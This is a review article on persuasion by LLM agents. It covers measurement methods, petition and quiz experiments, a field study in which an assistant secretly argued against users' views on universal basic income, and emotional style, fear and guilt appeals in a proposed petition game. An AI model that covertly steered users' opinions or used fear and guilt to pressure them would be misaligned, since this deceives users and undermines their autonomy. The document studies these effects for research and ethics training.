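# Flattery, fear and emotional tone in persuasion by LLM agents

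## Background: how persuasion by a conversational agent is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that learns from enormous collections of text how to continue a piece of writing, and by extension how to answer questions and hold a conversation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An LLM agent is a program that uses an LLM to converse in pursuit of a goal somebody gave it, such as changing a flight or changing what the other person thinks about a tax or a candidate. Researchers have published a sizeable literature on this kind of persuasion since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

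*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a review of this literature, defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to shift someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. It includes only studies that record a response from a human recipient, which excludes those that show only that a text looks persuasive. The definition is broad enough to include deception, which Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, would call manipulation instead.

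Researchers set an agent's position with a system prompt, hidden instructions that fix its goal, role and style before the conversation starts. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, wrote a prompt telling the agent to win support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state tuition at public colleges. They capped each reply at 60 words, asked for an eighth-grade reading level, and supplied rebuttals to three objections they expected. They also told the model to name the user's feelings ("frustrated", "worried") and to plan every reply in a passage the user would not see. Small changes to the prompt can reverse an agent's position. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, produced prompts for and against universal basic income from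 a single template, changing only the words for the stance.

The line about naming feelings is an instruction to use affective rhetoric, which is persuasion that works by arousing feelings such as pride, fear or guilt, with or without reasons. Suppose two agents must each win support for cutting the speed limit on residential streets from 30 to 20 miles an hour. Here is what each might write (the messages and their figures are invented).

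> *Factual:* Last year the town recorded 46 injuries on streets with a 30 limit. In the two districts that switched to 20, injuries fell by a fifth, and the average car journey took 40 seconds longer.

> *Emotional:* Picture your neighbour's little girl stepping off the kerb after her ball. You hear the brakes, and then her mother. How would you live with having said 30 was fine?

A fact-checker could test the injury count, the fall and the 40 seconds. The number of such checkable claims in a message or conversation is its information density. The emotional message contains almost none, though it relies on an unstated one, that a slower car would have stopped in time. Real messages are seldom purely informational or purely emotional, since an injury statistic can also frighten people. Experimenters therefore usually vary the agent's instructions and then examine the messages it writes.

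### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one basic design. Participants first rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them either to an agent instructed to persuade them or to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The largest example is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which included 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Its conversations ran from two to ten turns, seven on average, and took about nine minutes.

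Suppose 2,000 people rate the 20-mile limit. Half of them then talk to a persuasive agent, and their average rating rises from 48 to 58. The other half chat with a neutral agent about houseplants, and their average rises from 48 to 50. Attitude change, the difference between a person's rating before and after the conversation, averages 10 points in the first group and 2 in the second. The effect of the persuasion is the difference between those averages, 8 percentage points. The 2-point change in the control group might come from people thinking the question over or using the scale inconsistently, and without a control group researchers would attribute it to the agent. Researchers assign people to large groups at random so that the groups differ only by chance in age, politics or how much they drive.

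That protection weakens if people leave, because when users annoyed by the agent quit, the average among those who remain rises without any added persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. Their main results held when they reran the analysis using each missing person's starting rating as the final one.

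The persuasive conditions in their experiments had an average effect of 9.4 points. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. When the researchers recontacted participants a month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

An average effect of 8 points on a rating scale can mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest did not move. It does not mean that 8 people in 100 changed sides.

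### Standard deviations and odds ratios

To compare results from different scales, researchers usually divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers spread around their average. If the ratings in the speed-limit example have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 SD. The same calculation works on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". However, the result also depends on how much the sample's answers vary. In a more like-minded sample with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same 8-point shift would be 0.40 SD.

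Studies often report yes-or-no outcomes as odds ratios instead, which are hard to interpret without the starting rate. Suppose 40 percent of a control group would sign a petition, compared with 50 percent of those who talked to the agent. The odds of signing are 40 to 60, or 0.67, in the control group and 50 to 50, or 1, in the other, so the odds ratio is 1 divided by 0.67, or 1.5. The difference here is 10 percentage points. If only 2 percent of the control group would sign, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to about 3 percent, a difference of one point.

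### Opinions, impressions and signatures

All of this assumes that the outcome is an attitude, but the political scientist Druckman also includes behaviours, emotions and identity in his framework for persuasion research. An easier measure is perceived persuasiveness, which is how convincing people judge a message to be. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such judgements when it rated the political persuasion risk of its o1 model. They point out that perceived and actual effectiveness rarely correlate, so the rating could be too high or too low. My guess is that the problem is worse for emotional messages, but only an experiment with real before-and-after ratings can settle that.

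Action is harder to measure but closer to what campaigns want. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had agents ask British participants to sign real petitions on subjects from child poverty to facial recognition. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation. In the second and larger of two experiments, the conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points over a control group that discussed a neutral topic.

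The versions of the agent that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Opinion shifts came mostly from people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. By contrast, O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared message effects within 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was much the same for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The petition experiments do not overturn that result, because eight strategies are a small sample and their effects on signing all fell within 7.5 points of each other, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Still, an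 agent's effect on opinions is weak evidence of how well it would collect signatures.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that, once a conversation is under way, current models are more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers. But nearly all such experiments pay people to discuss a set topic. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what an agent can do when the topic isn't guaranteed.

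The researchers built a general-purpose assistant with web search and voice, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups. For 1,422 users, they gave the assistant a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. The assistant was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. Another 1,106 users kept the unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey. All participants could earn $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

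| Effect, in the direction the agent argued | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no item | 1 | 21 |

The yes-or-no item counts support for $1,500 a month as a vote in favour and a neutral or opposed answer as a vote against. Half a point on the five-point scale becomes 21 percentage points on this item because many people were close to the cutoff and a modest shift moved them across it. Half a point would be about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in their British surveys. The stealth effect only just reached statistical significance on the full index, and the 1-point figure has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7.

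Limited exposure explains part of the tenfold gap. UBI came up in only about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers increased exposure by adding an economics story to every user's news digest and suggesting economic topics on the home page.

Exposure cannot fully explain why the stealth instruction had a smaller effect than the overt conversation. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people who heard such an argument, its effect on them was roughly 0.07 SD (the average effect of 0.034 SD divided by 0.51), about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings for UBI had 2.4 times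 as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

In stealth conversations that touched on UBI, the sentences naming it totalled a median of 54 words, against 212 in the overt chat, and the assistant often conceded the policy's benefits before criticising it. Timing also favoured the overt chat, because those participants answered the questions straight after it, while a stealth user might have seen the last mention weeks before. Among people who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 SD, although this group was not random. If the overt effect faded over a month as GPT-4o's did in Britain, it would still be about 0.14 SD, twice the estimate for stealth users who heard an argument. Velez and colleagues dropped a planned second survey that would have tested this. Some participants in the overt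 chat may also have adjusted their answers towards what the researchers seemed to want, and the comparison with a neutral chat does not rule this out.

Secrecy was probably not the main obstacle. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with an assistant. For a random half of the users, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. Compared with a balanced assistant, it moved opinion by 0.17 SD, five times the stealth effect on UBI. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and had nearly disappeared by nine weeks. The comparison with UBI is loose because the topics differ, but a hidden agenda is more effective when someone else has raised the subject.

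A company could build a more persuasive agent than the one in the field experiment. The experiment's instruction was deliberately restrained, the models had no special training in persuasion, and participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive content. But pushing harder would have drawbacks, since even this mild version made users rate the assistant as slightly more biased and left them less willing to recommend it. Other design choices made persuasion easier. The researchers picked UBI because few Americans hold firm views on it, and they paid people to keep chatting.

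### Getting people to talk

An agent that argues openly doesn't have to find an opening, but people have to choose to talk to it. Chen and colleagues borrow the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, where a voter must receive the message before accepting it. Survey experiments measure acceptance. To measure reception, the team bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with a political bot. The first campaign cost about $200 and reached 14,523 accounts. It produced 650 clicks and 55 conversations in which the user wrote anything, or roughly one for every 264 accounts.

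Next they offered $1 for taking part, which brought in 248 people. Of these, 59 percent said nothing to the bot, and only 73 wrote two or more messages. Unprompted political talk is also rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, Claude's developer, in which elections and voting accounted for 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that research has focused too much on persuasiveness and too little on exposure, and the figures from Meta support his argument. Experiments on an agent's tone are therefore limited if participants have to stay for the conversation. They can compare how well a frightening agent and a calm one persuade people who are already listening, but they cannot show which agent would have driven more people away.

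Chatbots have become better at getting people to accept a message. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models with 19,145 participants and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. It is less certain that chatbots are cheaper. The 2025 paper estimated the cost per persuaded voter at $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement, but it used different assumptions for each. The chatbot estimate assumes the full effect measured in the survey experiment, while the video estimate assumes only 1 percent of the measured effect, the lowest figure given by the 12 experts consulted. At the median expert's figure of 14 percent, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

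## Setting an agent's emotional arousal and verbal intensity

In a proposed computer game, the player walks along Market Street towards a stall that sells organic fruit and vegetables, and meets six LLM agents on the way, in random order. Each agent tries to get the player to sign a petition for a controversial policy. The suggested policies include unrestricted use of AI in education, AI judges in the legal system, a ban on all electronic surveillance, and free medical care from AI models instead of human doctors. The player needs coins to shop, and the agents pay more for a well-argued conversation than for a signature.

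Prégent and Grinbaum published the game in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (October 2026) as a training exercise called "Emotional AI". Trainees play an ethicist who is about to advise the game's designer. Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilot training sessions that year, three of which used exercises of this type. They gathered informal feedback on the training but report no results from anyone playing the game.

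The exercise belongs to AIOLIA, a European Union project that turns principles of AI ethics into practical measures. AIOLIA does not appear to have published a trial of the game. The Embassy of Good Science's *AIOLIA* page listed ten cases in May 2026, from recruiters' AI tools to companions for senior citizens, and *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues, 2026) summarises the project's six European use cases. Neither includes a persuasion game, but both are older than this one and could not have reported a trial of it.

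Two settings define an agent's style. Emotional arousal, meaning how activated or agitated a message sounds, is either calm or urgent. Verbal intensity, meaning how far the wording departs from neutral, is low, medium or high. A designer could give each of the six agents a different combination of these settings, although the exercise leaves this open. According to Prégent and Grinbaum, the settings lead some agents to use flattery or appeals to pride or fear, while others offer restrained logical arguments. The two settings can't produce that difference alone, because a calm agent can flatter and an urgent one can sound thrilled or terrified. The designer would also have to tell the agent which feeling to arouse.

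### From a setting to a sentence

A program applies a style setting by adding a description of it to the agent's instructions. Prégent and Grinbaum give no prompts, but Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, publish one from an experiment on chatbot styles. Their template has a slot for the behaviour the chatbot should encourage, a slot for what the user has just typed, and a slot for the style. The rest stays the same in every condition, including a limit of one or two sentences. For Market Street, the style slot might hold two lines like these:

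> *Urgent:* Use short sentences and direct requests. Stress the present moment. Do not invent deadlines.
>
> *High intensity:* Use strong adjectives and absolutes such as "utterly". Do not add or drop any facts.

Here is one argument for AI judges in all six combinations (the messages and their figures are invented).

| Intensity | Calm | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Small claims here wait eleven months for a hearing. An AI judge could rule within a week, and either side could appeal to a human. Please consider signing the petition. | Small claims are waiting eleven months right now. An AI judge could rule within a week. Either side could appeal to a human. Please sign today, before you walk on. |
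| Medium | Small claims here wait eleven long months for a hearing. An efficient AI judge could rule within a week, and either side could appeal to a human. Signing would help. | Eleven long months, and small claims are still waiting! An efficient AI judge could rule within a week. Either side could appeal to a human. Please don't delay. Sign now. |
| High | Small claims here languish for eleven months, which is utterly indefensible. A superb AI judge could rule within a week, and either side could appeal to a human. Do sign. | Eleven months! Small claims are languishing right now, and it's utterly indefensible! A superb AI judge could rule within a week! Either side could appeal to a human! Sign now! |

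Every message is 30 words long and makes the same three checkable claims, about the wait, the speed of a ruling and the right of appeal. Arousal changes the rhythm and the form of the request, while intensity changes the adjectives and verbs. The two settings aren't fully separate, since exclamation marks could belong to either. Some words also add to the three claims. "Superb" and "indefensible" are judgements that the calm, low-intensity message doesn't make, and "today" hints at a deadline that doesn't exist.

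### Checking that the agent obeyed

A model may ignore a style instruction or follow it only for the first few turns, so an experimenter has to score the messages it writes. In *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents debate 146 controversial topics. They told the agents to use or avoid one of four kinds of argument: causal, empirical, emotional or moral. A separate model checked whether each argument followed its instruction and could send it back for revision up to twice.

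Ji and colleagues then had five copies of GPT-4o, each with a different invented demographic profile, score the resulting 11,420 arguments. The rank correlation between instruction and score (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.79 for emotional argument and 0.86 for moral argument. When 355 college-educated people rated a sample, their ratings of emotional argument correlated with the model's at 0.60, the lowest figure of the four. An LLM judge, a language model used to score text, can therefore be used to check whether a whole batch of messages followed an emotional instruction, but it will misplace many individual messages.

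Those scores concern emotional argument in general. For arousal in particular, *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) includes a prompt for a separate model to rate a text's arousal from 0 to 1. The rating is for the emotional state expressed in the text, not the author's true state or the rater's own.

A designer of Market Street could have a judge that doesn't know the settings score every message on both arousal and intensity. Urgent messages should score higher on arousal than calm ones at all three levels of intensity, and intensity scores should rise with each level whether the agent is calm or urgent. If switching from calm to urgent raises the intensity score as much as switching from low to high does, the game effectively has only one setting. The scoring should cover the whole conversation, because Prégent and Grinbaum have the agents respond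 to the player's style, and an agent may drift towards it. People should also rate a sample, since players may see only bad punctuation in a message that an LLM scores as urgent.

### What an emotional prompt changes

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind What You Ask For*, tested how much a single word in a prompt changes the output. They used twelve models from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and Anthropic, all released before 2025, and topics such as the death penalty and climate change. They asked the models for arguments to change someone's mind, specifying emotional arguments in one prompt, rational arguments in another, and neither in a baseline prompt. They then used a program to measure what percentage of the words in each answer fell into various psychological categories.

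Emotional prompts produced more emotional words. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the broad affect category reached 11 percent of all words. Anxiety words were also most common under the emotional prompt in every model, although they never reached half a percent. Surprisingly, the emotional prompt also produced the highest rates in most of the categories that the researchers had chosen as signs of rational persuasion, including words for insight, tentativeness and certainty. But ten of the twelve models used more causal words under the rational or baseline prompt. Anger words were more common in rational answers than in emotional ones.

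Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues conclude that emotional prompts can still generate complex rational arguments. Their word counts are weak evidence for this, because good and bad reasons can use the same vocabulary. A more useful result is that emotional answers contained the most words expressing certainty and the most all-or-none words, both marks of high verbal intensity. A designer who asks only for more feeling will probably get stronger wording as well, unless the prompt rules it out.

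The kind of argument changed too. Four researchers labelled 517 of the answers for six well-known principles of influence. Emotional answers made more use of liking, scarcity, people's wish to be consistent with their commitments, and social proof (pointing out that other people already agree). Rational answers relied on authority and social proof. So an experiment that compares "emotional" with "rational" prompts without fixing the content is partly comparing appeals to the reader's commitments with appeals to experts. The answers also varied in length. The emotional and rational prompts described the reader's gender and personality while the baseline prompt didn't, so the baseline is a poor comparison for either.

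### What models do without a style setting

An agent given a goal but no style setting will mostly persuade by giving reasons. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations began with questions adapted from Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations, and an LLM wrote the user's side. Another model checked each reply for 40 persuasive techniques.

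All but three of 7,657 LLM replies written without any instruction to persuade contained at least one persuasion technique. This is less alarming because the techniques include logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9 percent of replies. Framing was the next most common, at 34.3 percent. Among popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63.4 percent contained a technique and 22.6 percent contained a logical appeal. The human comments used negative emotion more often than the LLM replies, by about ten percentage points, and also used personal testimony more often.

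When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be as persuasive as possible, the models used their usual tactics more. Logical appeals rose to 77.4 percent of replies and framing rose by 18.4 points, while invitations to reflect fell by 17.6 points to 3.7 percent. By default, a persuasive agent relies more on logic than on emotion, so affective rhetoric in Market Street would come mainly from the designer's instructions.

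The defaults also vary with the model and the topic. Qwen3 used appeals to positive emotion 11 points more often than the average for all five models, while Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9 points more often. Encouragement appeared in 53.1 percent of replies in conversations about mental health, compared with 19.6 percent overall. So the same prompt for "medium intensity" might produce a different level of intensity in a petition on medical care than in one on surveillance.

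### What theory predicts

The arousal setting comes from a model of emotion that the psychologist James Russell published in 1980. He placed feelings on two axes, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (sleepy or calm to highly activated). Two feelings can have similar arousal but opposite valence, as terror and delight do at the high end of arousal and sadness and contentment do at the low end. An agent set to urgent could therefore be warning of a disaster or celebrating an opportunity.

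Russell's model describes feelings but doesn't predict how they affect persuasion. That requires a further assumption, and researchers commonly assume that strong arousal leaves people less capacity to weigh arguments, so they rely more on shortcuts such as how expert or confident the speaker seems. If that is right, urgency should help an agent with a weak case and reduce the advantage of having a strong one.

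The main account of verbal intensity is language expectancy theory, which Michael Burgoon and other communication researchers developed from the 1970s onward. It holds that people have expectations about how a given kind of speaker should talk. Breaking those expectations makes a speaker more persuasive if the audience likes the departure. If the audience dislikes it, the speaker becomes less persuasive and may push people towards the opposite view. Credible speakers have more latitude, so a respected doctor can become more persuasive by calling a policy "catastrophic", while a stranger who uses the same word becomes less persuasive.

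It is an open question whether an LLM agent is more like the doctor or the stranger. People who use chatbots every day have learned to expect reasons in an even tone, so a high-intensity agent would break their expectations, but the theory doesn't predict whether they'd find it refreshing or pushy. Either result would fit the theory if expectations weren't measured beforehand, so an experimenter should ask players before the game how they expect an AI campaigner to talk and how much they would trust one.

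The theory of psychological reactance, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, predicts backlash more definitely. Reactance is the urge to reassert a freedom that someone seems to be threatening. It depends on how much a message pressures the reader, not on how strong its adjectives are. "Sign now!" should provoke more reactance than "Please consider signing", and the calm message that calls the courts' delays "utterly indefensible" might provoke none.

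### Direct, polite and hesitant chatbots

Cox and colleagues tested reactance with 158 American participants, who each imagined being in two situations. One situation was having high blood pressure and planning to eat fast food. Participants told a chatbot their plan, and the chatbot tried to correct it in one of three styles. The direct version told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite version made a suggestion ("have you considered…"). The "verbal leakage" version let a blunt opinion slip out, hesitated with an "um", and then corrected itself with a phrase such as "perhaps not the most health-conscious choice".

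| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot was the most persuasive and caused the least anger. Participants' written answers were consistent with this. A researcher who did not know which style each person had seen sorted the answers by whether the message had changed the person's plan. People said they would change what they did in 33 percent of answers about the polite chatbot, 22 percent for verbal leakage and 11 percent for the direct chatbot. Some participants reported a backlash against the direct chatbot. One wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that it was correct.

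But participants called the polite chatbot "bland" and "generic", and one expected to forget what it had said. Participants were divided over verbal leakage. Some compared the chatbot to a sarcastic friend and said the tone made them want to listen, while others found it rude or doubted its competence. Nobody in this study could walk away from a dull agent, but a player on Market Street might.

On average, even the direct chatbot produced little anger, and even the polite one scored below the middle of the scale for persuasiveness. The statistical tests appear to treat each person's two sets of ratings as independent, which overstates the certainty, but the gaps between polite and direct are large enough that they would probably remain under a stricter analysis. A bigger limitation is that the study used imaginary scenarios and measured perceived persuasiveness, not attitude change. The scenarios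 covered diet, sleep, spending, travel, water use and voting, but included no policy arguments.

The main difficulty with Market Street is that none of its styles corresponds to an arousal or intensity setting. "You should not use a hosepipe" is a command without a reason, but it is neither urgent nor strongly worded. The study is decent evidence that commands annoy people, and it suggests that people will resist an urgent agent if it expresses its urgency as orders. It provides little evidence about how players respond to an agent that sounds excited but leaves the choice to them.

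### Confident wording against paid human persuaders

Confident language seems to have the opposite effect, at least when people are unsure of a fact. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. A chat partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker picked the answer they argued for.

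Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time and the answer the human persuader argued for 59.9 percent of the time. Claude's lead was 3.5 points when the persuaders argued for the correct answer and 10.3 points when they argued for the wrong one. When Claude argued for wrong answers, accuracy was 55.1 percent, compared with 70.2 percent among people who took the quiz alone.

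To find out why, Liu and colleagues counted three kinds of words in the chats. Maximizers mark the top of a scale ("completely", "totally"), boosters mark a high degree ("deeply"), and hedges express doubt ("maybe"). Claude used more maximizers than the humans did, but fewer boosters and hedges. Only maximizers predicted whether quiz takers went along with the persuader. In a statistical model, they accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage.

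This is the closest thing to evidence for the high-intensity setting, and it is weak. Nobody assigned the number of maximizers at random, so the persuasion may come from something else that accompanies them. Claude also wrote more than the human persuaders, averaging 70 words per chat compared with their 14. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 used even more maximizers than Claude, yet its overall advantage over the human persuaders was too small to distinguish from chance. The results also suggest that "high intensity" is too coarse a setting. A prompt that asks for strong language would raise both maximizers and boosters, but in the comparison with Claude only maximizers had any apparent link to persuasion.

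Liu and colleagues also found that emotional content did not explain Claude's advantage. They measured sentiment, which is how positive or negative the words are. More positive wording went with more compliance, but Claude's messages were no more positive than the humans'. Sentiment corresponds to valence, so a frantic message and a gloomy one can get the same score, and we can't infer anything about urgency from this finding.

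Claude's lead over the humans also shrank over the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about a point with each further one, mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they went along with Claude less often afterwards (60.5 percent of the time, against 72.6 percent otherwise). Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way. Language expectancy theory would explain this as a loss of credibility, after which listeners no longer accept strong language from the speaker. Repetition is another possible explanation, because an LLM judge found many more repeated rhetorical patterns in both models' messages than in the humans'.

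Confidence helped on quiz questions, and commands hurt in lifestyle advice. These results are compatible because a confident factual claim gives people information they want, while an order about dinner interferes with a choice they regard as their own. A petition involves both facts and a personal choice, so players may welcome confident claims about how long the courts take and still resent being told to sign. No study has tested confidence and commands separately on opinions about policy.

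### Turning the game into an experiment

Market Street could supply that test with some changes. It would need a factorial design, in which every policy appears in every style. In the obvious version of the game, each agent has one policy and one style. If players then moved furthest towards AI judges, and the agent arguing for AI judges was urgent, either the urgency or the policy could be responsible.

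Six versions of the game can cover all 36 pairings of six policies and six styles, with each pairing appearing exactly once. In the first version, the agent arguing for AI judges is calm and low in intensity, the agent arguing for the surveillance ban is calm and medium in intensity, and so on through the list. Each later version moves every agent to the next style. A player meets six agents, each with a different policy and style. A computer assigns players to versions at random.

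The content has to stay the same while the style varies. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) did this when it compared a text-based game with other formats, by having GPT-4.1 build the game's plot around the same set of arguments and facts that the other formats used. On Market Street, every agent for a given policy would work from the same fact sheet and send the same number of messages with the same word limit. Otherwise, a high-intensity agent that writes twice as much could be more persuasive because it gave more reasons. An LLM judge could then count the claims in each conversation to confirm that the totals match.

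Players would rate all six policies from 0 to 100 before starting the game, ideally along with a few others so that the topics don't stand out. They would rate each policy again after talking to its agent. Some players should have neutral conversations instead, as a control group. Signatures would be a poor substitute for ratings because the game offers coins. The researchers would also have to keep the transcripts and ratings, with the players' consent, because the game as Prégent and Grinbaum describe it erases all conversations at the end and keeps only the coin total.

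The number of players depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. A gap of 2 points between a calm and an urgent agent would be about a fifth of the average effect in the large British experiments. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 15 points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 225 ÷ 4 = 882, or about 900 people per group.

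The standard deviation of 15 depends on adjusting for the ratings from before the conversation. Suppose the final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and correlate at 0.8 with the first ones. Adjusting for the first ratings then reduces the standard deviation to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 15. Without this adjustment, the researchers would need 2,450 people per group. Halving the difference to 1 point while keeping the adjustment would quadruple the required number, to about 3,500 per group.

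What counts as a group depends on the question. These totals are based on one persuasive conversation per person and exclude the control group.

| Question (2-point difference) | People needed | Total across all six styles |
|---|---|---|
| Does urgent differ from calm? | 882 per arousal level | 1,764 |
| Does high intensity differ from low? | 882 per intensity level | 2,646 |
| Does one particular style differ from another? | 882 per style | 5,292 |
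| Does urgency add 2 points more at high intensity than at low? | 1,764 per style | 10,584 |

The first row needs the fewest people because everyone in the experiment counts toward either the calm half or the urgent half, whatever the intensity. The last row needs twice as many people per style as the third because it compares two differences, each with its own error. Yet the last row's question may be the most interesting one for a designer, who has to choose a combination of settings and can't assume their effects add up.

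If each player met all six agents, the researchers would get more ratings per person, but the ratings would no longer be independent. A player who has just talked to an urgent agent may find the next one soothing, or may have stopped listening to any of them, as Liu's quiz takers gradually did with Claude. Because the order is random, the researchers can guard against this by analysing the first encounters separately, as a simple experiment with one conversation per person. They can then use the later encounters to test whether a style still works on someone who has already heard several sales pitches.

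## Appeals to fear and guilt

An appeal to fear presents a threat to move the listener towards a position or an action. Public health campaigners have used such appeals for decades, so most of the theory and evidence comes from messages about smoking, cancer and infections. Unlike a poster, an LLM agent can read a person's reply to a frightening message and change its next one.

### How an appeal to fear works in theory

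The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why some frightening messages fail. Her *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) describes two judgements that a listener makes in turn.

The listener first judges the threat by how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the danger seems trivial or remote, they stop there and the message has no effect. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they assumed their own homes were safe.

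A listener who takes the threat seriously then considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). An agent on Market Street that wanted a ban on electronic surveillance could address all four points in four sentences (invented here).

| What the listener judges | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Susceptibility | The cameras on this street record every face that passes, including yours. |
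| Severity | One false match could put you in a police cell overnight. |
| Self-efficacy | Signing takes ten seconds. |
| Response efficacy | The last petition with this many names forced the council to vote. |

People who believe they can avert the danger try to do so, which Witte calls danger control. They change their minds, form an intention or act, as when someone worried about skin cancer starts wearing sunscreen. People who feel threatened and helpless try to reduce their fear instead, which she calls fear control. They avoid the subject, deny the danger, or decide that the speaker is manipulating them. In the model, perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they accept or reject the message.

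Witte calls the point where threat begins to outweigh efficacy the critical point. As an agent describes the danger, someone who thinks a petition might help could become more willing to sign until they reach that point, then give up on the whole subject. An agent that responds to every doubt with a worse danger could push a user past it mid-conversation. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts Janis and Feshbach's 1953 observation that anxious audiences sometimes turn on the communicator. In a chat, this would show up in the user's replies and might give the agent some warning.

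The model is hard to use for prediction because threat and efficacy have no common unit. A researcher can explain any failed appeal afterwards by supposing that the threat was too great. A fair test has to measure both perceived threat and perceived efficacy.

An appeal to guilt focuses on the listener's own conduct. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations with LLMs, describes the tactic as suggesting that the user would be irresponsible or selfish not to comply. The emotional message about the 20-mile speed limit used this tactic in its question about how the reader would live with having said 30 was fine. Like an appeal to fear, an appeal to guilt arouses an unpleasant feeling and then offers an action that would relieve it. The listener can also escape the feeling by rejecting the accusation.

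Less evidence supports appeals to guilt. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) cites work by Antonetti and colleagues in which people who expected to feel guiltier complied more. Appeals that combined text with images also kept people persuaded for longer than text alone, which puts text-only agents at a disadvantage.

### What experiments on fear appeals found

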